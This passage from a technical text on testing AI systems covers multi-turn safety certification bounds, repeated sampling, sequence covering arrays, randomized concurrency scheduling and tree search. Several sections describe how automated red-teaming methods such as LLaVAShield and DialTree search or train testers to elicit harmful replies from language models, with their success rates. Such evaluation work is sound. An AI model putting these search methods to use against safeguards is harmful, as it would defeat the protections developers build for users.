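*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MTCR, which is meant to slow the decay. The paper first proves that the decay is unavoidable in general. If each turn is an independent draw with the same chance of failure, multiplying the per-turn probabilities of safety gives the exact probability of a safe conversation, so no other calculation can improve on it. MTCR therefore assumes that conversations have structure that independent draws lack.

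The first assumption is that conversations fall into clusters, which Liu and colleagues call modes, and seldom move between them. MTCR certifies turns within a cluster separately from turns that cross to another. Suppose a crossing is safe with probability 0.9 and any other turn with probability 0.98. A tester who knows only the worst case has to use 0.9 for every turn, so the lower bound on the probability that all 20 turns are safe is 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. If at most three turns are crossings, the bound rises to 0.98^17 × 0.9^3 ≈ 0.52.

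The second assumption, safety persistence, is that each turn has at least probability β of both being safe and preserving a fixed share of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. The bound for k turns is then β^k, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly if β is higher than the worst-case safety of a single turn.

In tests on six models from 2023 and 2024, MTCR gave modestly higher bounds than plain multiplication. GPT-4o had the best results, with a certified probability of at least 0.55 of staying safe for five turns, against 0.44 from plain multiplication, and 0.32 against 0.20 for ten turns. For LLaMA-2-7B, the only model tested at 20 turns, the bound at that length was 0.02. GPT-4o actually stayed safe in 78% of scripted, escalating conversations of five turns and 62% of those with ten, well above the bounds. Liu and colleagues put the sampling error at five percentage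 points or less, which is too low for 100 conversations per setting. If 55 of 100 are safe, the exact interval runs from about 45% to 65%. The observed rates still exceed the bounds after this correction.

MTCR certifies much less than "safe for ten turns" suggests. The adversary may change at most five characters of a reference message, which covers typos but not rewording. The clusters come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the kinds of conversation an attack leads to. The theorems also require worst-case values, but the experiments estimate them from 100 samples per cluster. Liu and colleagues estimate persistence by sampling because, as they concede, their mathematical condition for it fails in many practical settings. Until someone can certify a turn against rewording, a random sample with a stated distribution is more useful evidence for most testers.

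### Running the same inputs again

A random sample usually includes only one run of each set of inputs. Because the target's replies are partly random, one run without a failure doesn't show that those inputs never cause one. If they cause a failure one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is 1 − 0.9^N, so a tester needs 29 runs for that chance to exceed 95%. Inputs that fail half the time need five runs, and inputs that fail one time in 100 need 299. The same numbers apply after a repair. If a developer reruns the failing conversation five times without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in ten, because at that rate five runs would all pass 59% of the time.

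Testers sometimes try to avoid repeating tests by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word, but the output can still vary. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding errors. When two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can diverge from there. Even if the output were perfectly repeatable, it would show only one of the many replies that users of a normally configured model receive.

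In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), four small open models answered 876 harmful requests, each a single message rather than a conversation, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. At temperature zero it still changed for 5–12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one.

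Broadwater and Broadwater found that running each prompt only a few times misses many prompts that can produce unsafe replies. They ran 5,694 prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, and then 150 times each in a separate experiment. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe replies in the five runs, 790 produced at least one in the 150.

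### Repeats or new conversations?

Every repeat uses budget that could have paid for a new conversation. For estimating an average failure rate, new conversations are the better purchase. If a tester draws M conversations at random and runs each r times, the variance of the estimated rate is

(variance between conversations) / M + (variance between repeats) / (M × r)

With the total M × r fixed, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when every run uses a new conversation. The results from Qwen fit this, since five runs per prompt gave almost the same average as 150.

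Reports that mix counts of prompts with counts of replies are hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behavior on 4 of 328 prompts, with five replies sampled for each prompt. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33–3.09%. The share of harmful replies, which matters more to users, is unknown because the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies among the 1,640 sampled.

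Repeated runs are more useful when the tester wants to know which inputs are dangerous, and some prompts can be run more often than others. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-run results to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, then checked the ranking against the 150-run results. For Qwen, the top tenth of the list contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% expected for a random tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, it contained 18.7%. Picking prompts similar to known failures worked nearly as well for Qwen, finding about 24%. Most hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

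*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one. When there are few runs, this can leave many prompts untested. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method kept returning to prompts with uncertain results. After twice as many runs as there were prompts, it had tried only 51% of them, and its estimate for the rest depended entirely on prior assumptions.

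Repeats can also help estimate an average in one case. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a fixed list of tasks with several planned runs each, where the tester can carry out only some of the runs. One run per task may estimate the overall score well, but it doesn't show whether the other runs would agree, so a valid interval for the score has to stay wide. Repeating some tasks provides that information. If the tester repeats a fixed share of the tasks and all the repeats agree, the interval's width can shrink in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M, where M is the number of tasks.

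They tried this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 880 tasks and five runs of each. They took one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, for a total of 1,100 runs. Compared with drawing 1,100 runs at random from all 4,400, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

The advantage largely disappeared for longer sequences. The same method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions with recorded agent runs of up to two episodes, and in 27 of 528 with sequences of up to 1,000 responses. Cheng and colleagues also prove that in any long test where the decisive event can come at the last step, an unfinished run gives no information about the outcome, so a worst-case guarantee requires enough budget for complete runs. Testers therefore can't assume that a split between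 repeats and new cases that works for single answers will also work for long conversations.

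## How many tests cover every short ordering of events?

Drawing test conversations at random leaves the order of events to chance. A tester who can list the events in advance, and who expects failures to depend on the order of only a few of them, can instead write a small set of tests that contains every short ordering at least once. Such a set is called a *sequence covering array*. Each test runs all n events once, and for any t of the events, each of their t! possible orders appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues developed these arrays for software testing in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012), although mathematicians had studied them since the 1970s, according to *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024).

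### Six tests for 24 orderings

For pairs of events (t = 2), two tests are always enough: the events in any order, then the same list reversed. Triples take more. NIST gives six tests that cover every ordered triple of four events, a, b, c and d:

| Test | Ordered triples it contains |
|---|---|
| adbc | adb, adc, abc, dbc |
| bacd | bac, bad, bcd, acd |
| bdca | bdc, bda, bca, dca |
| cabd | cab, cad, cbd, abd |
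| cdba | cdb, cda, cba, dba |
| dacb | dac, dab, dcb, acb |

Four events have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered triples. Each test contains four of them, one for each event left out, so the six tests cover all 24 with no repeats. No array for triples can have fewer than six tests, because any three events can occur in six orders and each test contains only one of them. With five events, the minimum rises to seven.

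### More events are cheap, longer orders are expensive

*Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) compares arrays from several methods. The table gives the smallest number of tests in that comparison.

| Events | All possible orders | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 7 | 24 | 120 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 2 | 9 | 55 | 318 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 | 12 | 92 | 582 |
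| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 2 | 14 | 113 | 748 |

Increasing the number of events from 10 to 20 adds three tests at t = 3, while covering groups of four instead of triples at 20 events adds 80. The office agent's 20 actions form 6,840 ordered triples, and 12 tests cover them all. If the salary leak behaves as the first section assumed, at least one of the 12 will expose it.

Kuhn and colleagues built their arrays with a greedy method. The program generates many random orderings, counts how many still-uncovered groups each would cover, and keeps the one that covers the most. It then adds the reverse of that ordering, which covers just as many new groups, and repeats until every group is covered. The arrays in NIST's library come from this method and are somewhat larger than the best known. NIST's array for the triples of 20 events has 22 tests.

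The growth pattern follows from a short argument. A random ordering puts any particular t events in a particular order with probability 1/t!. The average ordering therefore covers 1/t! of whatever remains uncovered, and at least one ordering does no worse than average. If the program always finds such an ordering, then after k tests the number of uncovered groups is at most

n × (n − 1) × … × (n − t + 1) × (1 − 1/t!)^k

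This falls below one, and so to zero, once k reaches roughly t! × t × ln(n). The required k grows logarithmically with the number of events and factorially with the length of the order.

Instead of constructing the array, a tester could shuffle the 20 actions before each test. Each shuffle has a one-in-six chance of putting A, B and C in the leaking order, so 12 shuffles have an 89% chance of producing that order at least once. On average, they would leave about 767 of the 6,840 triples uncovered. The array is therefore only a modest improvement over shuffling for a single suspected failure, but it is more useful to a tester who wants to rule out failures from all 6,840 triples.

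The total work also depends on the length of each test. Each of the 12 tests runs all 20 actions, for a total of 240 steps. If the horizon stays at ten steps, a test can contain only 120 ordered triples, so the tester needs at least 57 tests. The greedy argument, adapted to ten-step tests, shows that about 500 are enough.

### Impossible orders and repeated events

Kuhn and colleagues devised the method for a confidential, mission-critical system in which a laptop works with several devices. Its test procedure had eight steps: boot the system, open an application, run a scan, and connect five peripherals. The steps could be arranged in 40,320 orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct. Testers had to connect the devices by hand, so running all 7,000 tests was not feasible.

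The team left out the boot step and generated a 12-test array for the other seven steps. Six of the tests were impossible to run because they put the scan before opening the application. Deleting them would have lost the other triples they covered, so the team repaired them by swapping steps or replacing one test with several valid variants. The final tests exposed several errors that no pair of events could explain, which a two-test array covering only pairs would have missed.

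A tester should remove only the orders that cannot happen, not those that are merely wrong. NIST argues for testing unusual orders because operators make mistakes even when they have instructions to follow a particular sequence, and the system should still respond safely. The same applies when an office worker asks the agent to send a file before it is ready.

Each test in a basic sequence covering array uses each event once, so the array misses failures that need a repeated event. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) allows repeats and treats each input as a combination of settings. In one example, a program can read or write a file, starting from the beginning or the last position. An error appears only when a write from the beginning fills the file and a write from the last position follows. The paper's six test inputs include both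 writes but don't trigger the error in the order listed, though they do if the third and fourth inputs are swapped.

Their remedy is to run s ordinary covering arrays one after another. Each array is a set of inputs that contains every combination of values for any t settings but ignores order. Together they cover every ordered series of s combinations, because the first combination appears in the first array, the second in the second, and so on. For example, four yes/no settings have 24 possible pairs of values and 24 × 24 = 576 ordered series of two pairs. Two six-input arrays run in a row, 12 inputs in all, cover all 576.

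Both kinds of array allow gaps between the events. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) also discusses coverage of adjacent combinations, for failures that occur only when one event immediately follows another. This takes many more tests, because a test of 20 different actions contains 1,140 ordered triples if gaps are allowed but only 18 consecutive ones. Covering all 6,840 triples consecutively would take at least 380 tests, compared with 12 when gaps are allowed. A tester who suspects that the distance between events matters, as it may when a model responds to its own history, therefore has to choose a much shorter list of events.

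### Random priorities in concurrent programs

A single run of a program with several threads can contain thousands of events, so listing them all in advance is often impractical. Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), the randomized scheduler of Burckhardt and colleagues from the first section, does not need such a list. In a program with n threads and k steps, PCT gives the threads random priorities. To look for a bug of depth d, it also picks d − 1 steps at random as change points. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the initial priorities.

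A common bug shows why this works. One thread checks that an object exists and then uses it, but another thread deletes the object between the check and the use. The deleting thread won't run too early if it starts with the lowest priority, and the probability of that is 1/n. The first thread must then pause between the check and the use, which happens if the single change point falls there. If only one step is suitable for the change point, the probability is 1/k. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/(n × k), which is the general bound of 1/(n × k^(d−1)) for d = 2.

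One of the programs in the experiments was a component of Dryad, a Microsoft system for distributed computing. It had five threads, 9,631 synchronization steps (points at which threads can affect each other) and a bug of depth 2. The guaranteed probability per run is

1 / (5 × 9,631) = 1/48,155

At that rate, a tester would need about 144,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug. In practice, PCT found it in 16.4% of runs, so 17 runs would give the same chance. Ordinary stress testing, which runs the program repeatedly under heavy load, did not find it in a million runs.

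The bound is so far below the measured rate because it assumes the worst case. Often a change point can trigger the bug anywhere within a long stretch of code, or the faulty code runs many times, giving the bug many chances to appear. In another program, a queue shared by several threads, adding threads made the bug easier to find, even though the bound falls as threads are added. The researchers also tracked 168 ordered pairs of events in that program. Stress testing never covered more than 20% of them, while PCT eventually covered them all.

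### Covering only the orders that can happen

Chistikov and colleagues generalize sequence covering arrays to cases where some events must come before others, such as opening a file before reading it. They call a complete ordering that respects these constraints a schedule, and define a *d-hitting family* as a set of schedules in which every allowed ordering of every d events appears at least once. Without constraints, a d-hitting family is a sequence covering array with t = d.

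Constraints reduce the number of possible schedules but can increase the number of tests needed. Suppose the office worker sends 20 requests in a fixed order and one email can arrive at any of 21 positions. Two tests cover all allowed pairs, with the email first in one and last in the other. But to cover the triple "request 7, email, request 8", the email must arrive between those two requests, and the same holds for every other gap. Covering all allowed triples therefore takes all 21 schedules. If the 21 events could occur in any order, 12 tests would be enough, because a test could move the requests as well as the email.

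Other structures are easier. When each event triggers a few others, forming a tree, two schedules cover all allowed pairs, however large the tree is. For triples in a balanced tree, the number of schedules needed grows logarithmically with the number of events. In general, though, finding the smallest hitting family is computationally hard, even for pairs.

Chistikov and colleagues measure depth in events, while PCT measures it in ordering constraints. The number of events can exceed the number of constraints by more than one. The salary leak has three events and two constraints, but if A must come before B and, separately, C before D, two constraints involve four events. A depth of 3 in PCT can therefore correspond to four, five or six events, which matters when copying a depth setting from one tool to another.

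A hitting family for a known structure still requires the tester to know the events and constraints before the run. Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, extended PCT to events that appear only as the system runs. Their scheduler places each new event in a chain of events that depend on one another, gives the chains random priorities, and lowers some priorities at random points. If at most w events can be waiting at once and there are at most n events in total, a bug of depth d appears with probability at least

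1 / (w² × n^(d−1))

With 40 events and at most three waiting at any time, the bound for depth 2 is 1 in 360 per run. The method found bugs in the distributed systems Zookeeper and Cassandra, where it usually did better than unguided random scheduling.

### Does the guarantee help on real software?

*Fray* found 46 of 53 known bugs, compared with 27 for Java Path Finder and 26 for rr, two other tools that can control the order in which threads run. These figures are poor evidence for PCT because all three tools used random search in that comparison. Fray's advantage came from running programs faster, skipping irrelevant scheduling choices and working with more programs. Java Path Finder could not run the programs for 16 of the 53 bugs. Of the seven bugs Fray missed, six were of a type outside its scope and one was a deadlock it should have found.

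In a second experiment, the developers did compare search strategies. They ran 2,664 existing tests from three large Java projects, Kafka Streams, Lucene and Guava, for ten minutes per test with each strategy. Random walk picks any available thread with equal probability at each step. Like PCT, partial-order sampling uses random priorities, but it draws new ones for threads that compete for the same resource. SURW chooses threads with probability proportional to the number of events of interest they have left. The table shows the combined results for the three projects.

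| Strategy | Failing tests | Failing tests not caused by timed waits | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT, depth 3 | 323 | 125 | 9 |
| Partial-order sampling | 363 | 159 | 17 |
| SURW | 368 | 137 | 11 |
| Random walk | 291 | 141 | 11 |

PCT reported fewer bugs than random walk, the simplest strategy in the table. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees PCT a minimum chance of finding any bug but doesn't compare it with other methods on typical bugs. Random walk also easily finds bugs that many schedules expose. The two-bug gap may also be due to chance. Partial-order sampling did clearly better, probably because it focuses its random choices on threads that are about to access the same shared object.

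That idea can be useful without new theory. In *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012) cite an earlier study in which 66% of the concurrency bugs other than deadlocks involved only one variable, so they search for bugs involving a few variables at a time. The newest work uses AI for this kind of choice. In *REINS* (2026), a language model agent analyzes a program's code to guide the thread schedule.

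### What carries over to AI systems

An array covers only the events on its list. If the office agent leaks salaries when a request is worded a particular way, the tester has to list that wording as a separate event. Listing three wordings of each action gives 60 events. The array for triples grows only from 12 tests to 16, but each test now has 60 steps, so the total rises from 240 steps to 960. Such long tests also introduce effects from accumulated context and make it more likely that an unrelated event will prevent the failure.

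It may be better to test a shorter list of actions. The tester could group actions by the file, account or message they touch, much as Bindal and colleagues group thread interactions by variable, and reorder only the actions within a group. Covering every ordering of four actions takes 24 tests for six actions that affect the notes file, compared with 92 for all 20 actions. However, this approach may miss failures that involve actions from different groups.

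Later turns depend on the target's earlier replies, so the script and the trajectory can differ. Suppose a test asks the agent to write up the session and then to email the notes. If the agent refuses to write anything, the script has both requests in order, but the trajectory doesn't have both actions. Testers should count coverage from what happened in the run and rerun the orderings that did not occur. A scheduler like Ozkan and colleagues' handles new events as they appear, but its guarantee covers only the order of events, so if the target produces the dangerous event in one run out of ten, the chance of finding the bug falls accordingly.

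Some orderings of conversation turns are also possible but make no sense. *Lost in Conversation*-style experiments split a task into pieces and reveal one piece per turn. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues against shuffling the pieces, because a user might then ask to modify a variable before defining it, and the model's failure could be due to the confusing task. Its experiment therefore kept the pieces in their original order. A safety tester may still want to use a confusing order if a real user could produce it and the judge can tell a reasonable request for clarification from a failure.

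The biggest difference is that a covered order may not fail every time. Suppose the salary leak occurs in only 10% of runs that contain A, B and C in that order. If the array includes that order once, the leak has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the order has to occur 29 times. *Perfect sequence covering arrays* (2020) studies arrays in which every order appears exactly the same number of times. Even such an array would need 29 × 6 = 174 tests to include each order of three events 29 times. With random shuffles, each test has a 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60 chance of showing the leak, so 179 tests give the same 95% chance, and careful ordering saves at most five tests.

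### Applications to language models so far

No one appears to have published a test that applies a sequence covering array or PCT to the turns of a conversation or the actions of an agent. The closest direct use reorders parts of a single prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used NIST's six tests to reorder the four options of multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The share of questions whose answer changed under at least one of the six reorderings ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra.

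For four of the eight subjects, they also tried all 23 alternatives to the original order. With just the six reorderings, they found between 78% and 100% of the questions that the full set flagged, including 63 of 70 in business ethics. A small set of orders can therefore find most of what a large set finds, but these figures don't isolate the effect of order. The model sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering, and more tries give more chances for that to happen. In algebra it answered only 21% of the questions correctly, less than the average for random guessing, so it was probably guessing in many of the cases where its answer changed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that tests of language models may need to include each ordering more than once.

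*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) introduces StateGen, a related method that generates programs that each make five calls to software interfaces. StateGen keeps only feasible calls and uses coverage of transitions between pairs of calls to guide generation. The resulting benchmark tests whether models can carry out tasks that require several calls, but it does not run the same calls in every short order to see which orders fail.

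PCT fits most naturally where several agents share files or other data, because each agent can serve as a thread. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) looked for conflicts in 300 sessions with agents based on GPT-4o. In a workflow with three agents, one kind of conflict appeared in only some sessions because the model varied the order of its tool calls. The software detected conflicts in the orders that occurred and did not steer the agents toward new ones. *Position* (2026) calls for benchmarks that measure how agents behave when nothing coordinates their access to shared data.

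Running such tests would be slow. Lyu and Zhang (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that one agent's operation can take minutes and that its changes to a live system take effect immediately, with no way to copy the system's state or hold the changes back. A tester would have to reset the environment for every schedule. With three agents, 60 steps and a depth of 2, PCT guarantees at least a 1 in 180 chance of finding a bug per run. Based on that guarantee alone, a 95% chance of finding the bug would take 538 runs, or more than three weeks of hour-long runs done one at a time. The Dryad result suggests that the actual number could be far smaller, but nobody has measured it for agents.

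## How does tree search choose which conversation to continue?

Tree search uses the results of earlier tests to choose which conversation to continue. The tester runs several continuations of the same opening, scores each one, and spends more of the budget on the openings that scored well. A covering array, by contrast, sets every test in advance, so the target's replies can't influence which sequences come next. Tree search is best known from programs that play games such as Go. Its value for testing depends on whether early scores in a conversation predict later failures.

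### The tree and the four steps

Each node of the tree is a history, everything that has happened in a session so far, and each edge is a move by the tester. For the office agent, the root is an empty session with 20 edges, one for each action. The edge for request A (work out the average salary) leads to the history that contains A and the agent's response. Sending request A and then request B leads to a different node from sending B and then A.

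The full tree for ten steps is far too large to build. Monte Carlo tree search builds a small part of it, one run at a time, by repeating four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the moves that a selection rule prefers until reaching a history with room for a new move.
2. Expansion: try one new move there and add the resulting history to the tree.
3. Simulation: continue the session from that point, usually with random moves, until it ends.
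4. Backpropagation: score the run and update the average score of every move on the path that led to it.

The usual selection rule picks the move a from history s with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score of the runs that made move a from history s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the tester tried a from s. The second term is a bonus for moves with few tries, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus.

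Suppose the tester has only three opening moves for the office agent and has made 20 runs. A run scores 0 if no salary figures left the spreadsheet, 0.5 if they reached the notes file, and 1 if they went out by email. With c = 0.5, the (invented) results give these totals:

| Opening move | Tries | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an inbox summary | 10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
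| Request A (average the salaries) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Make the file tool fail | 4 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The rule picks request A, although the inbox summary has the better average. If the next run from A scores 0, A's total drops to 0.54 and the rule picks the inbox summary next. With c = 0 there would be no bonus, and the rule would pick the inbox summary instead of A. With c = 2 it would pick the failing file tool, which has the worst results but the fewest tries.

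### When the list of moves never ends

The bonus is infinite for an untried move, so the rule selects every available move once before repeating any. That works for 20 actions but not for typed messages, because there is always another wording to try. Every run would begin with a new first message, and the tree would never grow beyond one step.

*Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting how many different moves the tester may try from a history. A new move is allowed only while the number already tried is below

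k × N(s)^α

where k and α are constants and α is less than 1. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a history can have about 25 different moves after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000. With k = 10 and α = 0.3, the limits are about 40 and 79. The second setting starts wider but soon forces the tester to return to messages it has already sent and explore what follows them.

### Stress tests for aircraft software

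Safety engineers used tree search to test aircraft software before anyone used it on chatbots. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototypes ran in a flight simulator, and the tester controlled the chance events, mainly how the pilots flew when the system gave them no instructions. A failure was a near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

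In a simulator, some failure is almost always reachable if the surroundings behave absurdly enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. They therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure, using a score with three parts:

- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't
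- the logarithm of the probability of each chance event along the way

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run scores highest. A failure that takes ten events loses 6.9 points if each event has a probability of 0.5, and 23 points if each has a probability of 0.1. The distance is an intermediate signal that lets the search rank a near miss above an uneventful flight.

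The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the pilots received the same instruction and stayed at similar heights, a flaw the developers were already addressing. Lee and colleagues point out that when the search found nothing, they could not tell whether no failure was reachable or the search had missed one.

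They also compared tree search with direct simulation, which draws the chance events at random, and gave both the same computing time. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased. Direct simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) later compared tree search with direct simulation on software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. In 5,000 runs each, tree search produced 4,394 failures and direct simulation produced 5, an even more lopsided result. But the 4,394 are not separate discoveries, because the search is designed to return to a failure it has found and look for more probable versions. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues note that some failures may differ only slightly. The first failure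 appeared on run 61 with tree search and run 128 with direct simulation, a much smaller difference that could be luck.

The approach can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same random events and rewarded near-collisions that occurred with only one of them. From 2,700 starting situations in each direction, they found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X had and 39 that only TCAS had. A developer could search in the same way for conversations in which a new model fails and the old one doesn't.

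Aircraft are easier to test than conversations because distance is a natural measure of how close a flight came to disaster, and because engineers have statistical models of how pilots fly. The two language-model systems described next use a judge's score instead of distance, and neither rewards the tester for staying close to what ordinary users would type, so the failures they find may be far less likely to occur in real use than those found by the aircraft searches.

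### LLaVAShield's search through conversations

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to collect unsafe conversations containing both text and images to train a content filter. One model plays the tester, another is the target, and a third, GPT-4o, scores the target's replies so far from 1 to 5. The score combines how harmful the replies are with how far they have advanced toward a stated harmful goal.

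Expansion adds one exchange to the conversation. If the target refuses, the tester may revise the message a limited number of times. If the target still refuses, the branch gets the lowest score. Simulation continues the conversation for a few more turns, and the last score goes back up the tree.

The selection rule differs from the standard one in two ways. It combines a branch's average score with the best score seen anywhere below it, so one success among many failures still counts. It also multiplies the bonus for rarely tried moves by the branch's current score, which favors conversations that already look harmful.

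For 348 harmful goals, the search and a later screening produced 756 unsafe conversations. Huang and colleagues then ran the search against seven models from 2024 and 2025, using 60 goals. It found an unsafe conversation for between 52% of the goals (GPT-5-mini) and 100% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Each success may have taken many attempts, so these percentages are not failure rates per conversation. The comparison also didn't include the same tester holding conversations without a tree, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

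Other projects apply tree search to agents. *COMPASS* (2026) runs the same four steps on agents that search for information, and passes the final result of each run back to every earlier step in that run. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) argues that random sampling wastes effort because it keeps drawing high-probability sequences. Its search method, BOA, also branches within a single turn, where it explores the highest-priority pieces first. Across turns, it searches breadth-first.

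### DialTree trains a tester with trees

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses trees for a different purpose, to train a language model to be a better tester. Its system, DialTree, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the tester against a 1-billion-parameter one.

For each harmful goal, the tester writes four different opening messages, gets a reply to each, writes four different follow-ups to each reply, and continues for up to five turns. There is no selection rule. DialTree extends every branch that has neither succeeded nor been cut by one of three *pruning* rules:

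- It drops a branch if the tester's output is malformed.
- It drops a branch if a classifier judges that the message has drifted from the goal.
- If more than 32 branches remain after a turn, it keeps 32 at random.

Without pruning, five turns with four branches each would produce 4^5 = 1,024 conversations per goal. A conversation receives a reward of 1 if a safety classifier flags any reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tester more likely to send the messages used in successful conversations. Since many conversations share an opening, the tester can learn which follow-up led to a harmful reply.

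Guo and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 new goals against 12 target models from 2024 and 2025. It succeeded in 81.5% of attempts on average, ranging from 53.5% against gpt-oss-20b to 90% against GPT-4.1-mini. The tester was trained with tree search but did not use it in these tests. It held one conversation of up to five turns for each goal, without branching or going back.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the trees with an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed. They trained two smaller versions of the tester on 200 goals with the same settings. One practiced on trees with two branches per turn, and the other on separate conversations. Averaged over ten targets, the success rate was 77.3% with trees and 68.8% without. Before any of this practice, the tester averaged 44% against the same targets, so about three quarters of the improvement came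 from practice and one quarter from the trees. The trees' share is uncertain because results vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated the full training five times, the success rates against five commercial models had standard deviations of 3 to 11 percentage points, and they reported no such spread for the ablation.

Larger trees did not always help. Success rose as depth increased from one turn to five but fell slightly at seven, perhaps because a single reward at the end gives little guidance about a long conversation. Increasing the number of branches from four to eight made the practice conversations more alike, because the tester began to repeat itself.

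### Going back to an earlier point

Tree search needs several continuations of the same history, so the tester must be able to return to it. With a chat model that has no tools, the tester can simply resend the stored messages and replies, followed by a different next message. The model has no other memory of the session, so it starts from the same position. Its next reply is still partly random, however, and both LLaVAShield and DialTree store only one reply for each move. A branch can therefore look safe because the model happened to give a safe reply that time.

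Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program, so they could not copy its state. To return to a point in a run, they restarted the simulator and replayed the same random seeds, the numbers that determine every chance event, up to that point. This works only if the same seeds always produce the same run. Few testers have that much control over a commercial language model, so they need to store its replies as well as the inputs.

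An agent with tools also changes the files and accounts around it. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, is based on the observation that if a search branches only the conversation, the agent's environment no longer matches its history. In the office example, suppose a tester runs A and B, returns to just after A, and tries C. If the notes file still contains the write-up from the abandoned branch, the agent will email salaries that it never wrote down in the current history. The judge will then report that A and C alone caused a leak, which can't happen in a real session.

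*SPROUT* avoids such errors by restoring the conversation and the whole disk to the same step. It saves only the changes since the last checkpoint, so it is practical to save one after every tool call. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a desktop computer, saves the state of a virtual machine at stable moments, along with a short description of the open applications, window layout and relevant files. A retry starts from the last valid snapshot before the run went wrong.

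Neither kind of snapshot can recall an email or undo a change on an outside server. A tester who wants to branch after such actions needs simulated services that can also be reset. Petri, which can also roll conversations back, uses the auditing model to simulate the agent's environment.

### No signal, no advantage

Suppose the salary leak happened only if the first three requests were A, B and C, in that order. With 20 actions to choose from, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible openings, and a tester who learns nothing before the leak may have to try them all. If the tester got a signal after finding A, and another after adding B, they would need at most 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 tries.

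Without a signal, every run scores 0 until the first failure. All the averages in the selection rule are then 0, so only the bonus for rarely tried moves affects the choice. The rule therefore spreads its runs evenly over the available moves, which is no better than choosing at random.

The earlier table avoided this problem by giving half a point when salaries reached the notes file. But a tester has to suspect the leak already to add that rule, as with the state abstraction in the first section. A general judge of harmful behavior would give the lowest score to both working out an average and updating some notes, because neither looks harmful. The scores therefore help tree search least when a failure is built from harmless-looking steps.

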